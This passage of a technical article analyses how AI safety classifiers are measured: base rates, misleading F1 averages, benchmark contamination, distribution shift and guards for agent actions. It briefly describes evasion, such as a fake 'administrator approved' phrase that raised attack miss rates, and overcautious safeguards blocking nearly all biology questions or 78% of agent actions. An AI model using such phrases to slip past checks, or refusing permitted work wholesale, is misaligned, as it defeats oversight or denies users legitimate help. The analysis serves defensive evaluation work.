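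Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. The table shows its results on a million messages, first when half are violations and then when 1,000 are. It also shows the results if the false positive rate were 0.1%.

| Violations in a million | False positive rate | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 2% | 450,000 | 10,000 | 97.8% | 93.8% |
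| 500,000 | 0.1% | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% | 94.7% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% | 62.1% |

If one message in 1,000 is a violation, a 2% false positive rate produces about 20 false alarms for each violation. Cutting that rate to 0.1% raises precision from 4% to 47%. On the balanced benchmark, the same improvement adds only one point to F1, so a buyer comparing F1 scores would hardly notice it.

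A flag is more likely right than wrong only if the false positive rate is below roughly the recall times the violation rate (r × p), or 0.09% in this example. Published rates are often far higher. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) measured Llama Guard 3 at 85% recall and a 9% false positive rate on a curated set of violations. At one violation in a thousand, fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.3% for a compact guard model, which is lower but still about 48 times the 0.09% limit.

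Solving the formula for the prevalence, p, using the results for IBM's self-harm detector shows that about a third of its test set must have concerned self-harm, compared with about 0.14% of the real passages.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces the idea that precision depends on prevalence to earlier work on the base-rate fallacy, the habit of ignoring how common something is when judging the evidence for it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Summaries built on recall and the false positive rate, such as AUROC, don't depend on prevalence.

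*TRACE* calls F1 a reliable indicator of whether a guard's judgements are correct. That holds only for traffic with about the same share of violations as the test, although the benchmark also reports both error rates separately. On a balanced test, a model that flags everything can even outscore one that doesn't. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 paired records of AI agents at work, and models have to predict from the early steps whether an agent will end up doing something unethical. The very small Qwen3-0.6B had an F1 of exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, while the larger Qwen3-4B averaged 0.510. Flagging everything gives a score of 0.667 when half the cases are violations, so the smaller model almost certainly did that. If only one case in a thousand were a violation, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.002.

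Switching to another summary statistic doesn't necessarily help. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision and recall can mislead when a test inflates the share of rare events, and suggests the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four kinds of outcome. But that coefficient also depends on prevalence, and for the example classifier it falls from 0.88 on the balanced benchmark to 0.19 on the traffic. The paper also suggests discussing false positives in relation to the number of permitted messages, which is more useful because readers can see how much work the false positives will cause.

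### How common violations are in real chatbot traffic

Published estimates of how often violations occur range from one message in 10,000 to more than one conversation in four. Much of the difference comes from how researchers defined a violation and whose conversations they studied.

OpenAI's figures are probably the best guide to traffic on a large general chatbot, though they cover only mental health. The company applied written definitions of each kind of distress to ChatGPT's production traffic and estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The share of weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania is higher, at 0.07%. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement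 have a large effect when events are so rare.

A narrower service can attract more of a particular kind of violation, such as jailbreak attempts. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that users of the British government's assistant made 508 jailbreak attempts in 26,508 questions across two pilots, a rate of about 1.9%. The assistant uses a language model to check incoming questions for jailbreaks, according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, but the Government Digital Service doesn't say whether the 508 are that model's flags or attempts that staff confirmed. The distinction matters because a check with a 2% false positive rate would flag about 530 of 26,508 questions even if nobody had attempted a jailbreak.

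*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system at Uber, says that live block rates identify examples worth investigating but, without labelled messages, can't show how often the classifier is wrong. Block rates also can't show how common violations are. In the worked example, the classifier flags 2.1% of messages when only 0.1% of all messages are violations.

Human review removes the false alarms from such a count. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) studied public requests to Grok, xAI's chatbot, for images on the social network X. A language model flagged conversations that seemed to have produced intimate images of people without their consent, and human reviewers confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.0% of all 50,041 conversations. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since nobody reviewed the conversations the model didn't flag. However, in 57 of the confirmed cases, users said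 they were the person in the picture and may have consented.

Automatic estimates of how many messages are toxic can be uncertain because classifiers disagree. In *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, the classifier Detoxify flagged 8.12% of users' messages as toxic and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. The rate is therefore 10.4% if one flag is enough and 3.7% if both are required. ToxicChat uses human labels instead, and about 7% of the real user prompts in its test set are toxic.

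*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found extremely harmful content in 26.78% of companion-chatbot conversations that users had chosen to share on Reddit. This is the highest figure, but it comes from the most selective sample. People presumably share the conversations they find striking, so it is weak evidence about companion apps as a whole. *ShareChat* (2025) also uses shared conversations and reports mean toxicity scores, from 0.0088 for Perplexity to 0.0407 for Claude. A mean of 0.0407 does not imply that 4% of messages were toxic, since many slightly rude messages could produce the same mean as a few vicious ones.

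Surveys of users count people rather than messages. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 3,270 British adults and found that a quarter of those who use chatbots at least weekly had tried jailbreaking, often out of curiosity or for fun. That quarter would include someone who tried it once and then sent a thousand ordinary messages.

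The next table applies the example classifier, with its 90% recall and 2% false positive rate, to several of these estimates.

| Traffic | Share counted as violations | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages, possible psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| ChatGPT messages, suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 2% |
| GOV.UK Chat questions, jailbreak attempts | 1.9% | 47% |
| Public Grok image conversations | 3.0% | 59% |
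| WildChat user messages, flagged by both classifiers | 3.7% | 64% |
| ToxicChat prompts | 7% | 77% |
| Companion-chatbot conversations shared on Reddit | 27% | 94% |

A bank's assistant would probably be near the top of the table for threats and hate. Requests for investment advice could be much more common because ordinary customers make them. The bank therefore needs to estimate the rate of each category separately. It can do this by labelling a random sample of messages, but rare categories need large samples. If one message in a thousand is a violation, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

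### Averaging F1 over unlike test sets

The 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis shows how the problem affects a published ranking. The firm ran safety classifiers on 7,232 prompts from three public sets: 1,699 from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest, a handmade set of 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts. The headline F1 average gives each set equal weight.

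Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, and the models tested included four from NVIDIA, some of them in several modes. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it published the prompts it used. Some models applied their built-in categories, while others, including gpt-oss-safeguard, applied a policy that Artificial Analysis wrote. The comparison covers only users' prompts, not assistant replies.

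Equal weighting stops ToxicChat from dominating the average, but it gives each XSTest prompt roughly 11 times the influence of a ToxicChat prompt. It also combines F1 scores that are not directly comparable, because 44% of XSTest's prompts are unsafe and only about 7% of ToxicChat's are. With the same error rates on both datasets, the example classifier would have an F1 of 93.5% on XSTest and 83.1% on ToxicChat.

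A hypothetical rival catches only 75% of violations but wrongly flags just 0.1% of permitted messages. This comparison assumes that each safeguard's error rates stay the same everywhere.

| | F1 at 90% recall, 2% false positives | F1 at 75% recall, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest (44% unsafe) | 93.5% | 85.7% |
| ToxicChat (7% unsafe) | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Average of the two | 88.3% | 85.4% |
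| Live traffic (0.1% unsafe) | 8.2% | 54.6% |

The classifier with higher recall has the higher average score, even though it scores lower on ToxicChat and does far worse on the live traffic. Adding a third test set with a high share of unsafe prompts would widen its lead. A company could avoid this by using each model's recall and false positive rate to calculate precision at its own prevalence of unsafe prompts. Artificial Analysis charts recall and specificity separately, and acknowledges that F1 alone doesn't show where the errors come from.

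The sets are also too small to measure very low false positive rates. A classifier that wrongly flagged none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts could still have a true false positive rate of about 1.2%, which would mean 12,000 false alarms in a million safe messages. XSTest's safe prompts are deliberately difficult, so the rate on ordinary messages may well be lower, but the test can't establish that.

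Figures from adversarial tests need the same care. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports 73% precision and 69% recall for a guardrail on a small set of handwritten cases, and cautions against treating either figure as a production rate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* gives a similar warning about prompts designed to produce forbidden images.

### Correcting a score for a different prevalence

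Prevalence also changes what a score means. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a balanced test set, so that 90% of the messages it scores 0.9 are violations. On live traffic, where violations are much rarer, far fewer than 90% of the messages with that score will be violations.

If prevalence is the only thing that has changed, Bayes' rule gives the correction. The odds of a violation are s / (1 − s), where s is the score. They equal the odds before anyone reads the message, p / (1 − p), multiplied by how much more often such a message occurs among violations than among permitted messages. Only the prior odds change, so

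new odds = old odds × [p_new / (1 − p_new)] / [p_old / (1 − p_old)]

and the corrected score is new odds / (1 + new odds).

When half of all inputs are violations, a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that an input is a violation. If only 0.1% are violations, those odds are divided by 999, which leaves about 0.009, or a probability of 0.9%. A score of 0.99 then corresponds to a probability of 9%, and a score must reach 0.999 for the probability to be 50%.

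Under its cost rule, the bank should block a reply when the probability that it contains investment advice is at least 5%. If the classifier was calibrated on balanced data, that 5% probability corresponds to a raw score of 0.981. The 80% threshold for insults corresponds to a raw score of 0.9997. A threshold set from a false positive budget on live messages doesn't need this conversion.

The formula assumes that live violations and permitted messages resemble their respective counterparts in the test set. If the test used blatant requests for stock tips while real customers only hint, the correction will be wrong. The formula also needs a good estimate of prevalence, since doubling the estimate doubles the resulting odds of a violation. Finally, it requires scores very close to 1 to be accurate, and many guard models have been overconfident in that range.

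### How false alarms add up over several checks

If each message goes through five independent checks instead of one, and each check stops 2% of permitted messages, a permitted message has a 0.98^5, or 90.4%, chance of passing all five. Together the checks stop 9.6% of permitted messages.

In practice, different checks often wrongly flag the same message. An airline customer who says she could kill for a coffee might trigger the detectors for threats, violence and harassment, but only one message is blocked. With five checks that each have a 2% false-positive rate, the combined rate would be 2% if they all made exactly the same errors and 10% if no two ever erred on the same message.

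False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. If a safeguard checks every question and every answer, a conversation of ten exchanges involves 20 checks. If each check had a 2% false positive rate and the errors were independent, about a third of innocent conversations would be blocked at least once. To block only 2% of innocent conversations, each check would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

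The meaning of a published rate therefore depends on what it counts. *DreamGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents, counts a whole run as flagged if any step triggers an intervention. A 2% rate per run is far better than 2% per step.

Requiring two checks to agree has the opposite effect, lowering both false positives and recall. Two independent checks with 90% recall each would together catch only 81% of violations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a multi-stage system like DoorDash's to guard against jailbreaks, described in its *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* reports that the first stage, which takes little compute, flags about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and that the final false positive rate is 0.05%. Anthropic's own paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*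 (2026), calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on production traffic, so it may include some correct refusals. The rate is very low under either definition, but this system has a narrower job than a general content filter.

### Whether recall is all that matters

False alarms cause problems of their own, and there are a great many of them when violations are rare. Precision therefore matters, even though for some harms a missed violation is almost always worse than an annoyed customer.

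The bank estimated earlier that a wrongly blocked reply costs £4 and a missed piece of investment advice costs £76. Suppose 1,000 replies in a million give such advice. The example classifier catches 900 of them and saves £68,400, but its 19,980 false alarms cost £79,920, so the bank would be better off with no check. The stricter classifier catches 750 and saves £57,000, and its false alarms cost only £3,996. The example classifier, which has higher recall, becomes the better choice only when a miss costs more than about £506, or 127 times as much as a wrong block.

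False alarms also take up reviewers' time. Reviewers see 22 false alarms for every real violation, and at one minute per flag, 20,880 flags take 348 hours. With the same recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the work would take 32 hours. Reviewers who nearly always see harmless messages may also start approving flagged messages without reading them closely, which would lower the whole system's recall.

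Anthropic's biology safeguards support the objection. At launch, the company blocked Claude Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but accepted it because misuse could be catastrophic. When a miss might contribute to a biological weapon, the cost rule favours a very low threshold. Sending a question to a weaker model also inconveniences the user less than refusing to answer.

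Even so, Anthropic soon narrowed the classifier by rewriting its rules to exempt more harmless uses and retraining it on new data. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related diversions by about 85%. According to the announcement, the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement includes no recall figure for either version. Anthropic was still working to reduce false positives when it released Fable 5.2.

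The safeguards had side effects for people who weren't asking for anything dangerous. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the safeguards intervened. That drop would give a scientist reason to choose another model. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, argued that Anthropic should drop a different category of refusals, those on the development of advanced AI models.

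Such complaints can lead a company to switch off a check or never deploy it widely. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that an earlier version refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which it says limited that version's viability. That refusal rate is less than a fifth of the 2% in the worked example. If managers switch off a check with 90% recall after three months, it catches about 23% of the year's violations, while a check with 75% recall that stays on all year catches 75%.

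## How classifiers do on prompts unlike the public test sets

Prevalence aside, a classifier's recall and false positive rate can get worse when a company's messages differ from those in public tests (distribution shift). Several studies report large falls in accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, and some suggest a possible cause is contamination, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the classifier's training data. Some of the falls are real, but their causes are less certain than the studies tend to imply.

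### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary chatbot conversations, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Most of Young's prompts present a questionable request as respectable work, such as academic research or a company's security test. Others appeal for sympathy, tell the model to ignore its instructions, or fall on the border between safety advice and misuse.

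Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91.0% of the public prompts, the best result of any model, but on only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests Granite may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new kinds of attack are likely.

However, the two accuracies are not comparable. The public part has 800 harmful prompts and 500 permitted ones, while the new part has 135 and 10. A filter that let everything through would be right on 38% of the public prompts and 7% of the new ones, so it would seem to lose about 32 points even though it detects nothing in either. (The rows of the paper's dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445. The extra hundred are permitted prompts, and the reported accuracies fit the smaller total.)

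A fairer comparison uses only the harmful prompts, and the published figures are enough to calculate it. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of the 935 harmful prompts, or 767. It classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. If those 49 include all ten permitted prompts, it caught 39 of the 135 new harmful prompts (29%) and 728 of the 800 public ones (91%). The table gives the same calculation for the nine models that have separate figures for the public and new prompts.

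| Model | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public → new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 91% → 29% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 85% → 37% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 83% → 43% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% → 27.6% | 49% → 22% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% → 24.1% | 49% → 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% → 51.0% | 59% → 47% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% → 29.7% | 34% → 24% |
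| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 51% → 46% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 22% → 19% |

If a model misclassified all ten permitted prompts, its detection rate on the new harmful prompts would be seven percentage points higher than the table shows. Sampling error adds up to about eight percentage points of uncertainty in either direction.

Qwen3Guard clearly does worse on these prompts, and several other models lose 25 points or more. Llama Guard 3 8B catches very little in either part, and its score barely changes. Nearly all of its 26-point fall in accuracy came from the change in the mix of prompts.

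Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small fall is also less impressive than it looks. The model failed to clear about a third of the permitted prompts. In 11% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, and Nemotron did the same in 14%. Granite failed to catch half of the harmful prompts, but Young reports that it let through only 12.5%, so the scoring software probably couldn't read many of its answers.

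Many companies would permit some of the new prompts that Young marked as harmful. The published examples include a customer asking for a late refund after a death in the family, and a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. About half of the 17 examples from the harmful categories are arguably harmless under an ordinary content policy. That could explain much of the drop in Qwen3Guard's detection rate, but probably not all of it. Even if all 39 prompts it flagged were real violations, more than two-thirds of the 135 prompts would have to be permitted for its detection rate to return to 91%.

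### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

A fall like Qwen3Guard's could have at least four causes, and each would show up in a different test.

| Explanation | Test | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Remove copies of test items from the training data and retrain | The score falls on those items and stays the same elsewhere |
| Overfitting to a style of prompt | Keep a whole dataset out of training, then test on it | The score falls even though no test item leaked |
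| Real difficulty | Give both sets of prompts to careful reviewers with the same written policy | The reviewers also do worse on the new prompts |
| Disagreement about the policy | Relabel both sets under the classifier's own policy | Much of the gap disappears |

Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination, and that overfitting to a style or real differences in ability could also explain the results. Young doesn't mention policy disagreement as a possible cause. The labellers agreed almost perfectly on the new prompts (kappa of 0.89), which is mild evidence that the prompts were not hard for somebody who knew the rules, but a guard trained on other rules could still get them wrong.

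### Test items in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test items in training data, does occur in safety classifiers, sometimes on a large scale. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish classifier, reports a search of the classifier's training data for the items in six public benchmarks. The search found 899 of the 900 items in one of them, PL-Guard, because the training data included that benchmark's test files. The paper excludes PL-Guard from its results. None of the 520 items in the test set used for its main comparisons was a copy of a training item.

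Filtering training data in advance doesn't always prevent overlap with the test sets. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a detector for jailbreaks and similar attacks. Its training data overlapped with 21.3% of the test prompts in Aegis 2.0 and 3.2% of those in ToxicChat. The team had checked the data against Aegis 2.0 while collecting it, but the stage that supplied most of the examples removed only exact matches of at least 40 characters. A stricter rule would have removed too many harmless Russian examples.

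Finding copies of test prompts in the training data doesn't show how much they raised the score. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for AI agents, compared each test instruction with its nearest neighbour in the training data and found that at least 99.7% had no close match. The tool descriptions were more alike, so the paper also tested a version of the model trained on filtered data, which did not do systematically worse. This is fairly good evidence that overlap doesn't explain the guard's results.

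Comparing a leaked test with a clean one is less convincing, because the two usually differ in other ways. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a ProtectAI detector had a perfect F1 on a test set that overlaps with public data. GuardNet's own detector was nearly perfect on a test with some declared leakage, but its AUROC was only 0.747 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts that, according to the paper, none of the classifiers had seen. The leak may have caused the difference, but the JailbreakBench prompts may also have been harder or less familiar in style. Young's study counted JailbreakBench among the public benchmarks that guards might have trained on, so whether a test is "unseen" has to be checked for each model.

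Outsiders can rarely see a vendor's training data, but they can sometimes tell from a model's output that benchmark questions leaked into it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes base models (language models before any fine-tuning) that were given a few questions from a benchmark and reproduced others from the same test set word for word, with the correct answers. A guard model built on such a base could retain the memorized questions. However, the study covers four general models and no guards, and Young ran no comparable check on Qwen3Guard. Contamination of Qwen3Guard remains possible, but the study doesn't show it.

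### Learning what a dataset looks like

A classifier can do worse on unfamiliar prompts than its test scores suggest, even if it saw none of the test items in training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations to separate attacks from harmless prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. On new prompts from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.997. When Fomin kept one dataset at a time out of training and tested the classifier on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. The drop was larger for some of the other language models.

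The likely reason is that the form of a prompt reveals its source. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a classifier that recognised the source could often infer the right label. It could learn, for instance, to label anything resembling an office email as safe. The gap still averaged 12.5 points across most of the datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts. Common techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their training data did not close it.

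Fomin's classifiers are simpler than commercial guards, but guard developers also tend to draw on the same few public datasets. Nandwana and colleagues trained Roblox's guard on 99,481 examples from BeaverTails and 14,773 from Aegis, and tested it on both dataset families. Even if no test items appeared in the training data, a good score on a familiar dataset is weak evidence of how well a guard will work for customers who write differently.

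The most useful test on guard models themselves is in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026). They collected 32,460 items from nine datasets and relabelled all of them under one list of 15 categories. They then fine-tuned several guards on seven of the datasets and tested them on the other two, ToxicChat and an OpenAI moderation dataset. Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 fell from 91% on new items from the seven training sources to 37% on the other two, and Llama Guard 3 8B's fell from 90% to 66%. Differences in definitions are unlikely to explain these drops, because the same categories applied to every dataset.

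Violations were rarer in the two unfamiliar datasets, which lowers F1 and explains some of the drop. But Qwen3Guard also caught a smaller share of the violations, as the published accuracy and F1 together show. They imply that on the unfamiliar data Qwen3Guard correctly flagged 5.4% of all items as violations, while another guard, ShieldGemma-9B, correctly flagged 15.4%. At least 15.4% of the items must therefore be violations, so Qwen3Guard caught at most 35% of them. The same method gives a recall of at least 91% on the familiar sources.

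This looks like the fall in Young's study, but two of the four explanations are weak here. The policy was the same for both sets, and the prompts can't have been too hard for models of this size, since Llama Guard 3 8B caught at least 62% of the violations after training on the same examples. Overfitting to the training sources is the most plausible cause. The fine-tuning may even have done harm, since Wang and Li report an F1 between 69% and 83% for the standard version of Qwen3Guard-8B on the same two datasets, though under the datasets' original labels. A company that fine-tunes a guard on its own examples should check that the guard still catches the violations it caught before.

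### Benchmarks that define harm differently

Mo and colleagues also give some idea of how often labels are open to dispute. Three language models from different companies labeled every item, and the team accepted a label without human review only if all three agreed on whether the item was safe and which categories it violated. The models agreed on 20,133 items, and people settled the other 12,327, or 38%. That figure overstates the disagreement about safety itself, because models also counted as disagreeing when they labeled an item unsafe but chose different categories.

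Agreement is much higher when the question is simpler. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu converted seven benchmarks to the same choice between flagging and not flagging. Two language models then relabelled 150 items under the published labelling policy without seeing the existing labels, and their answers closely matched those labels (kappas of 0.87 and 0.89). The labels therefore seem fairly reliable when everyone uses the same rule.

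Benchmarks and guards differ a great deal in what they count as a violation. Ethics, one of Hu's seven benchmarks, includes descriptions of immoral behaviour. A guard trained to detect crime, hate and self-harm probably won't flag an account of lying to a friend. Hu found that dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than general models, but that several missed more harmful items outside the areas their documentation covers. A company might find some of those misses acceptable.

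*CourtGuard* (2026) found conflicts of this kind when it compared benchmark labels with a policy based on MLCommons and OpenAI rules. It changed the labels that contradicted the policy, but stressed that the original benchmark wasn't necessarily wrong. In some datasets, for example, the label applies to the prompt alone, while in others it applies to the prompt and answer together. Labels for prompts that openly ask for help with wrongdoing rarely conflicted with the policy.

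No single setting can do well on benchmarks whose rules conflict. In Wang and Li's figures, Qwen3Guard's strict mode scores higher on some benchmarks and its loose mode on others. This holds at all three model sizes, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. A poor score on a new test may mean only that the test is based on rules the guard never learned, such as the industry regulations in GuardSet-X.

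### Larger models that seem to miss three-quarters of harmful content

The choice of test set can also change which guard looks best. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a workshop paper from the ICLR machine-learning conference, ranked 14 open models by recall on 79,331 public items. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard came first with 84%. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, caught 33%, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 25%. The paper concludes that many widely used guards are dangerously conservative, meaning too reluctant to flag.

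The overall figures don't show the large differences between the four datasets. The last row of the table uses false positive rates calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Dataset | Items | Qwen3Guard 4B | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, recall | 103 | 100% | 92% | 81% |
| StrongREJECT, recall | 154 | 55% | 93% | 83% |
| BeaverTails, recall | 11,553 | 95% | 63% | 36% |
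| RealToxicityPrompts, recall | 31,583 | 80% | 22% | 20% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, false positive rate | 35,938 | 46% | 11% | 7% |

HarmBench and StrongREJECT contain openly harmful requests. The two larger models catch at least 81% of them, and on StrongREJECT they do far better than Qwen3Guard. The larger models' low averages come mainly from RealToxicityPrompts, which supplies 73% of the harmful items and all of the permitted ones. It consists of sentences from the web that Google's Perspective service scored automatically for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues counted a sentence as harmful if its highest score was above 0.5. Much of this material is rude or abusive without asking a chatbot for anything. Llama Guard, whose standard list of hazards has no category for swearing, caught only 12% of the items labelled as profanity.

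The labels also seem to cover text that the guards did not see. The label for a RealToxicityPrompts item depends on the average score of a sentence's opening and its continuation. Harsh and colleagues say they evaluated only prompts, so the guards apparently judged the opening alone. A guard that passed a harmless opening could then be marked as missing harm because the continuation was vicious. The labels in BeaverTails likewise apply to a prompt and its answer together. These two datasets supply over 99% of the harmful items.

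The ranking also favours models that flag readily. Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 46% of the permitted items, against 7% for gpt-oss-safeguard, partly because Harsh and colleagues treated its "controversial" label as unsafe. If they had treated that label as safe, Qwen3Guard's recall would have dropped to 47% and its rank from first to tenth. Its false positive rate would then have been about 7%, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard's, but it would still have caught nearly twice as many harmful items. So Qwen3Guard's advantage over gpt-oss-safeguard on this test doesn't come only from flagging more items. Gpt-oss-safeguard's weak result is harder to explain than Llama Guard's, because the researchers gave gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy for each category.

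The finding about size is weaker. The paper describes an "inverse correlation" between size and performance, but its coefficient for size and recall is slightly positive, at 0.21, and could easily be due to chance with only 14 models.

The study also compares kinds of harm. On average, the 14 models caught 78% of suicide and self-harm items but only 43% of threats. The gap may have more to do with the datasets than with how hard threats are to recognise, because every self-harm item came from BeaverTails and nearly all the threats came from RealToxicityPrompts.

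### From chat messages to an agent's actions

Assistants that can send email or move money introduce a kind of violation that most content filters were not designed to catch. The July 2026 paper *What Can Be Enforced?* tested Llama Guard 3 8B on two sets of proposed actions. On a small curated set, which included destructive actions and attempts to leak data, it flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the permitted items. The second set came from AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Llama Guard flagged 54% of the attackers' instructions in that set, with a false positive rate of 10%.

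The samples are small. The curated set has 60 actions, and AgentDojo supplied 35 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks, so the true detection rate on such attacks could be anywhere from about 38% to 70%. The direction of the result is still easy to explain, because the test gave the guard the text of each instruction without its source, which is often the only thing that makes it a violation. An instruction to transfer money is proper if it comes from the customer but an attack if it comes from a web page the agent has just opened. A panel of models from seven companies agreed with one another more than with the test's labels, so the labels may reflect information that no classifier could have recovered from the text.

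A second experiment in the paper supports this explanation. It used 123 pairs of identical tool actions, such as sending a particular email. In each pair, the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted material in the other. A classifier that read only the action would do no better than 50% at picking the unauthorised version. With the full context, a general model with 3 billion parameters scored 56% and one with 7 billion scored 97%. More context can therefore help a great deal if the model can use it.

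Wording can affect detection even when the action and the policy stay the same. The researchers added a short phrase to the 35 AgentDojo attacks, claiming that an administrator had already approved them. For 8 of 11 general models used as judges, the share of attacks missed at a fixed threshold clearly rose, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Contamination and policy disagreement can't explain the rise, because the rest of the text and the correct label were unchanged.

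Training on agents' actions seems to help. Mo and colleagues trained a very small guard only on violations by agents and compared it with a guard of the same size trained on all 15 categories. On the agent categories, the specialist's average F1 was 94%, compared with 81% for the generalist. Both were trained on examples from the datasets used to test them, so the scores may well be lower on a company's own tools.

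Catching more attacks can also make an agent much less useful. *What Can Be Enforced?* used a general 3-billion-parameter model to approve or block each action by a simulated agent. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the model blocked 78% of all actions, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. A more lenient check with a 7-billion-parameter model blocked only 12% of actions and barely affected the agent's work, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and the reduction could be due to chance.

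## What live traffic reveals

Most of the tests described so far used prompts that researchers wrote or collected. A few studies instead scored classifiers on messages that people sent to a working product. Some of these studies also retrained the classifier on what they found and measured the change, which gives much better evidence about why it fails.

### OpenAI's moderation model in 2022

OpenAI built an early classifier to moderate the traffic on its own service. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) warned that a model trained on public data would not work well on that traffic. One reason was distribution shift, since public datasets mostly held short texts from sites such as Wikipedia and Twitter, while OpenAI's users sent much longer ones, often with several worked examples for the model to imitate. The other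 was that the public datasets defined harm differently.

Researchers trained the same kind of model on three collections of data and scored each version on messages from OpenAI's production traffic. The smallest collection had about 90,000 public examples. The next added 69,000 synthetic examples, and the largest also added 60,000 labelled production messages. The scores summarise precision and recall over all thresholds, and a perfect classifier would score 1.

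| Category | Public data | With synthetic examples added | With production messages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

The production messages made the dataset larger as well as more realistic, but its size explains little of the gain. The hate category is the fairest comparison because OpenAI designed many of the synthetic examples to improve it. Even there, the production messages raised the score by 0.292, about twice as much as the synthetic examples did.

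Another experiment suggests that message style was a large part of the problem. Markov and colleagues gave the model 100,000 unlabelled production messages and trained it to rely on features that public and production texts share. The self-harm score rose from 0.063 to 0.281, although the model had learned no new definition of self-harm. The technique added almost nothing once the training data included labelled production messages.

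The model also gave high hate scores to texts containing a "#", probably because many of the hate examples in its public training data were tweets.

Labelling production messages is slow when violations are rare. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, only 0.09% of messages concerned self-harm, so labelling 2,000 random messages would find about two. OpenAI therefore mixed random messages with ones that the current model scored highly or close to 0.5. About 1.85% of that mix concerned self-harm, or 37 in 2,000. Violations that the model confidently misses can appear only in the random part, as with IBM's self-harm detector.

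### Toxicity filters on chatbot questions

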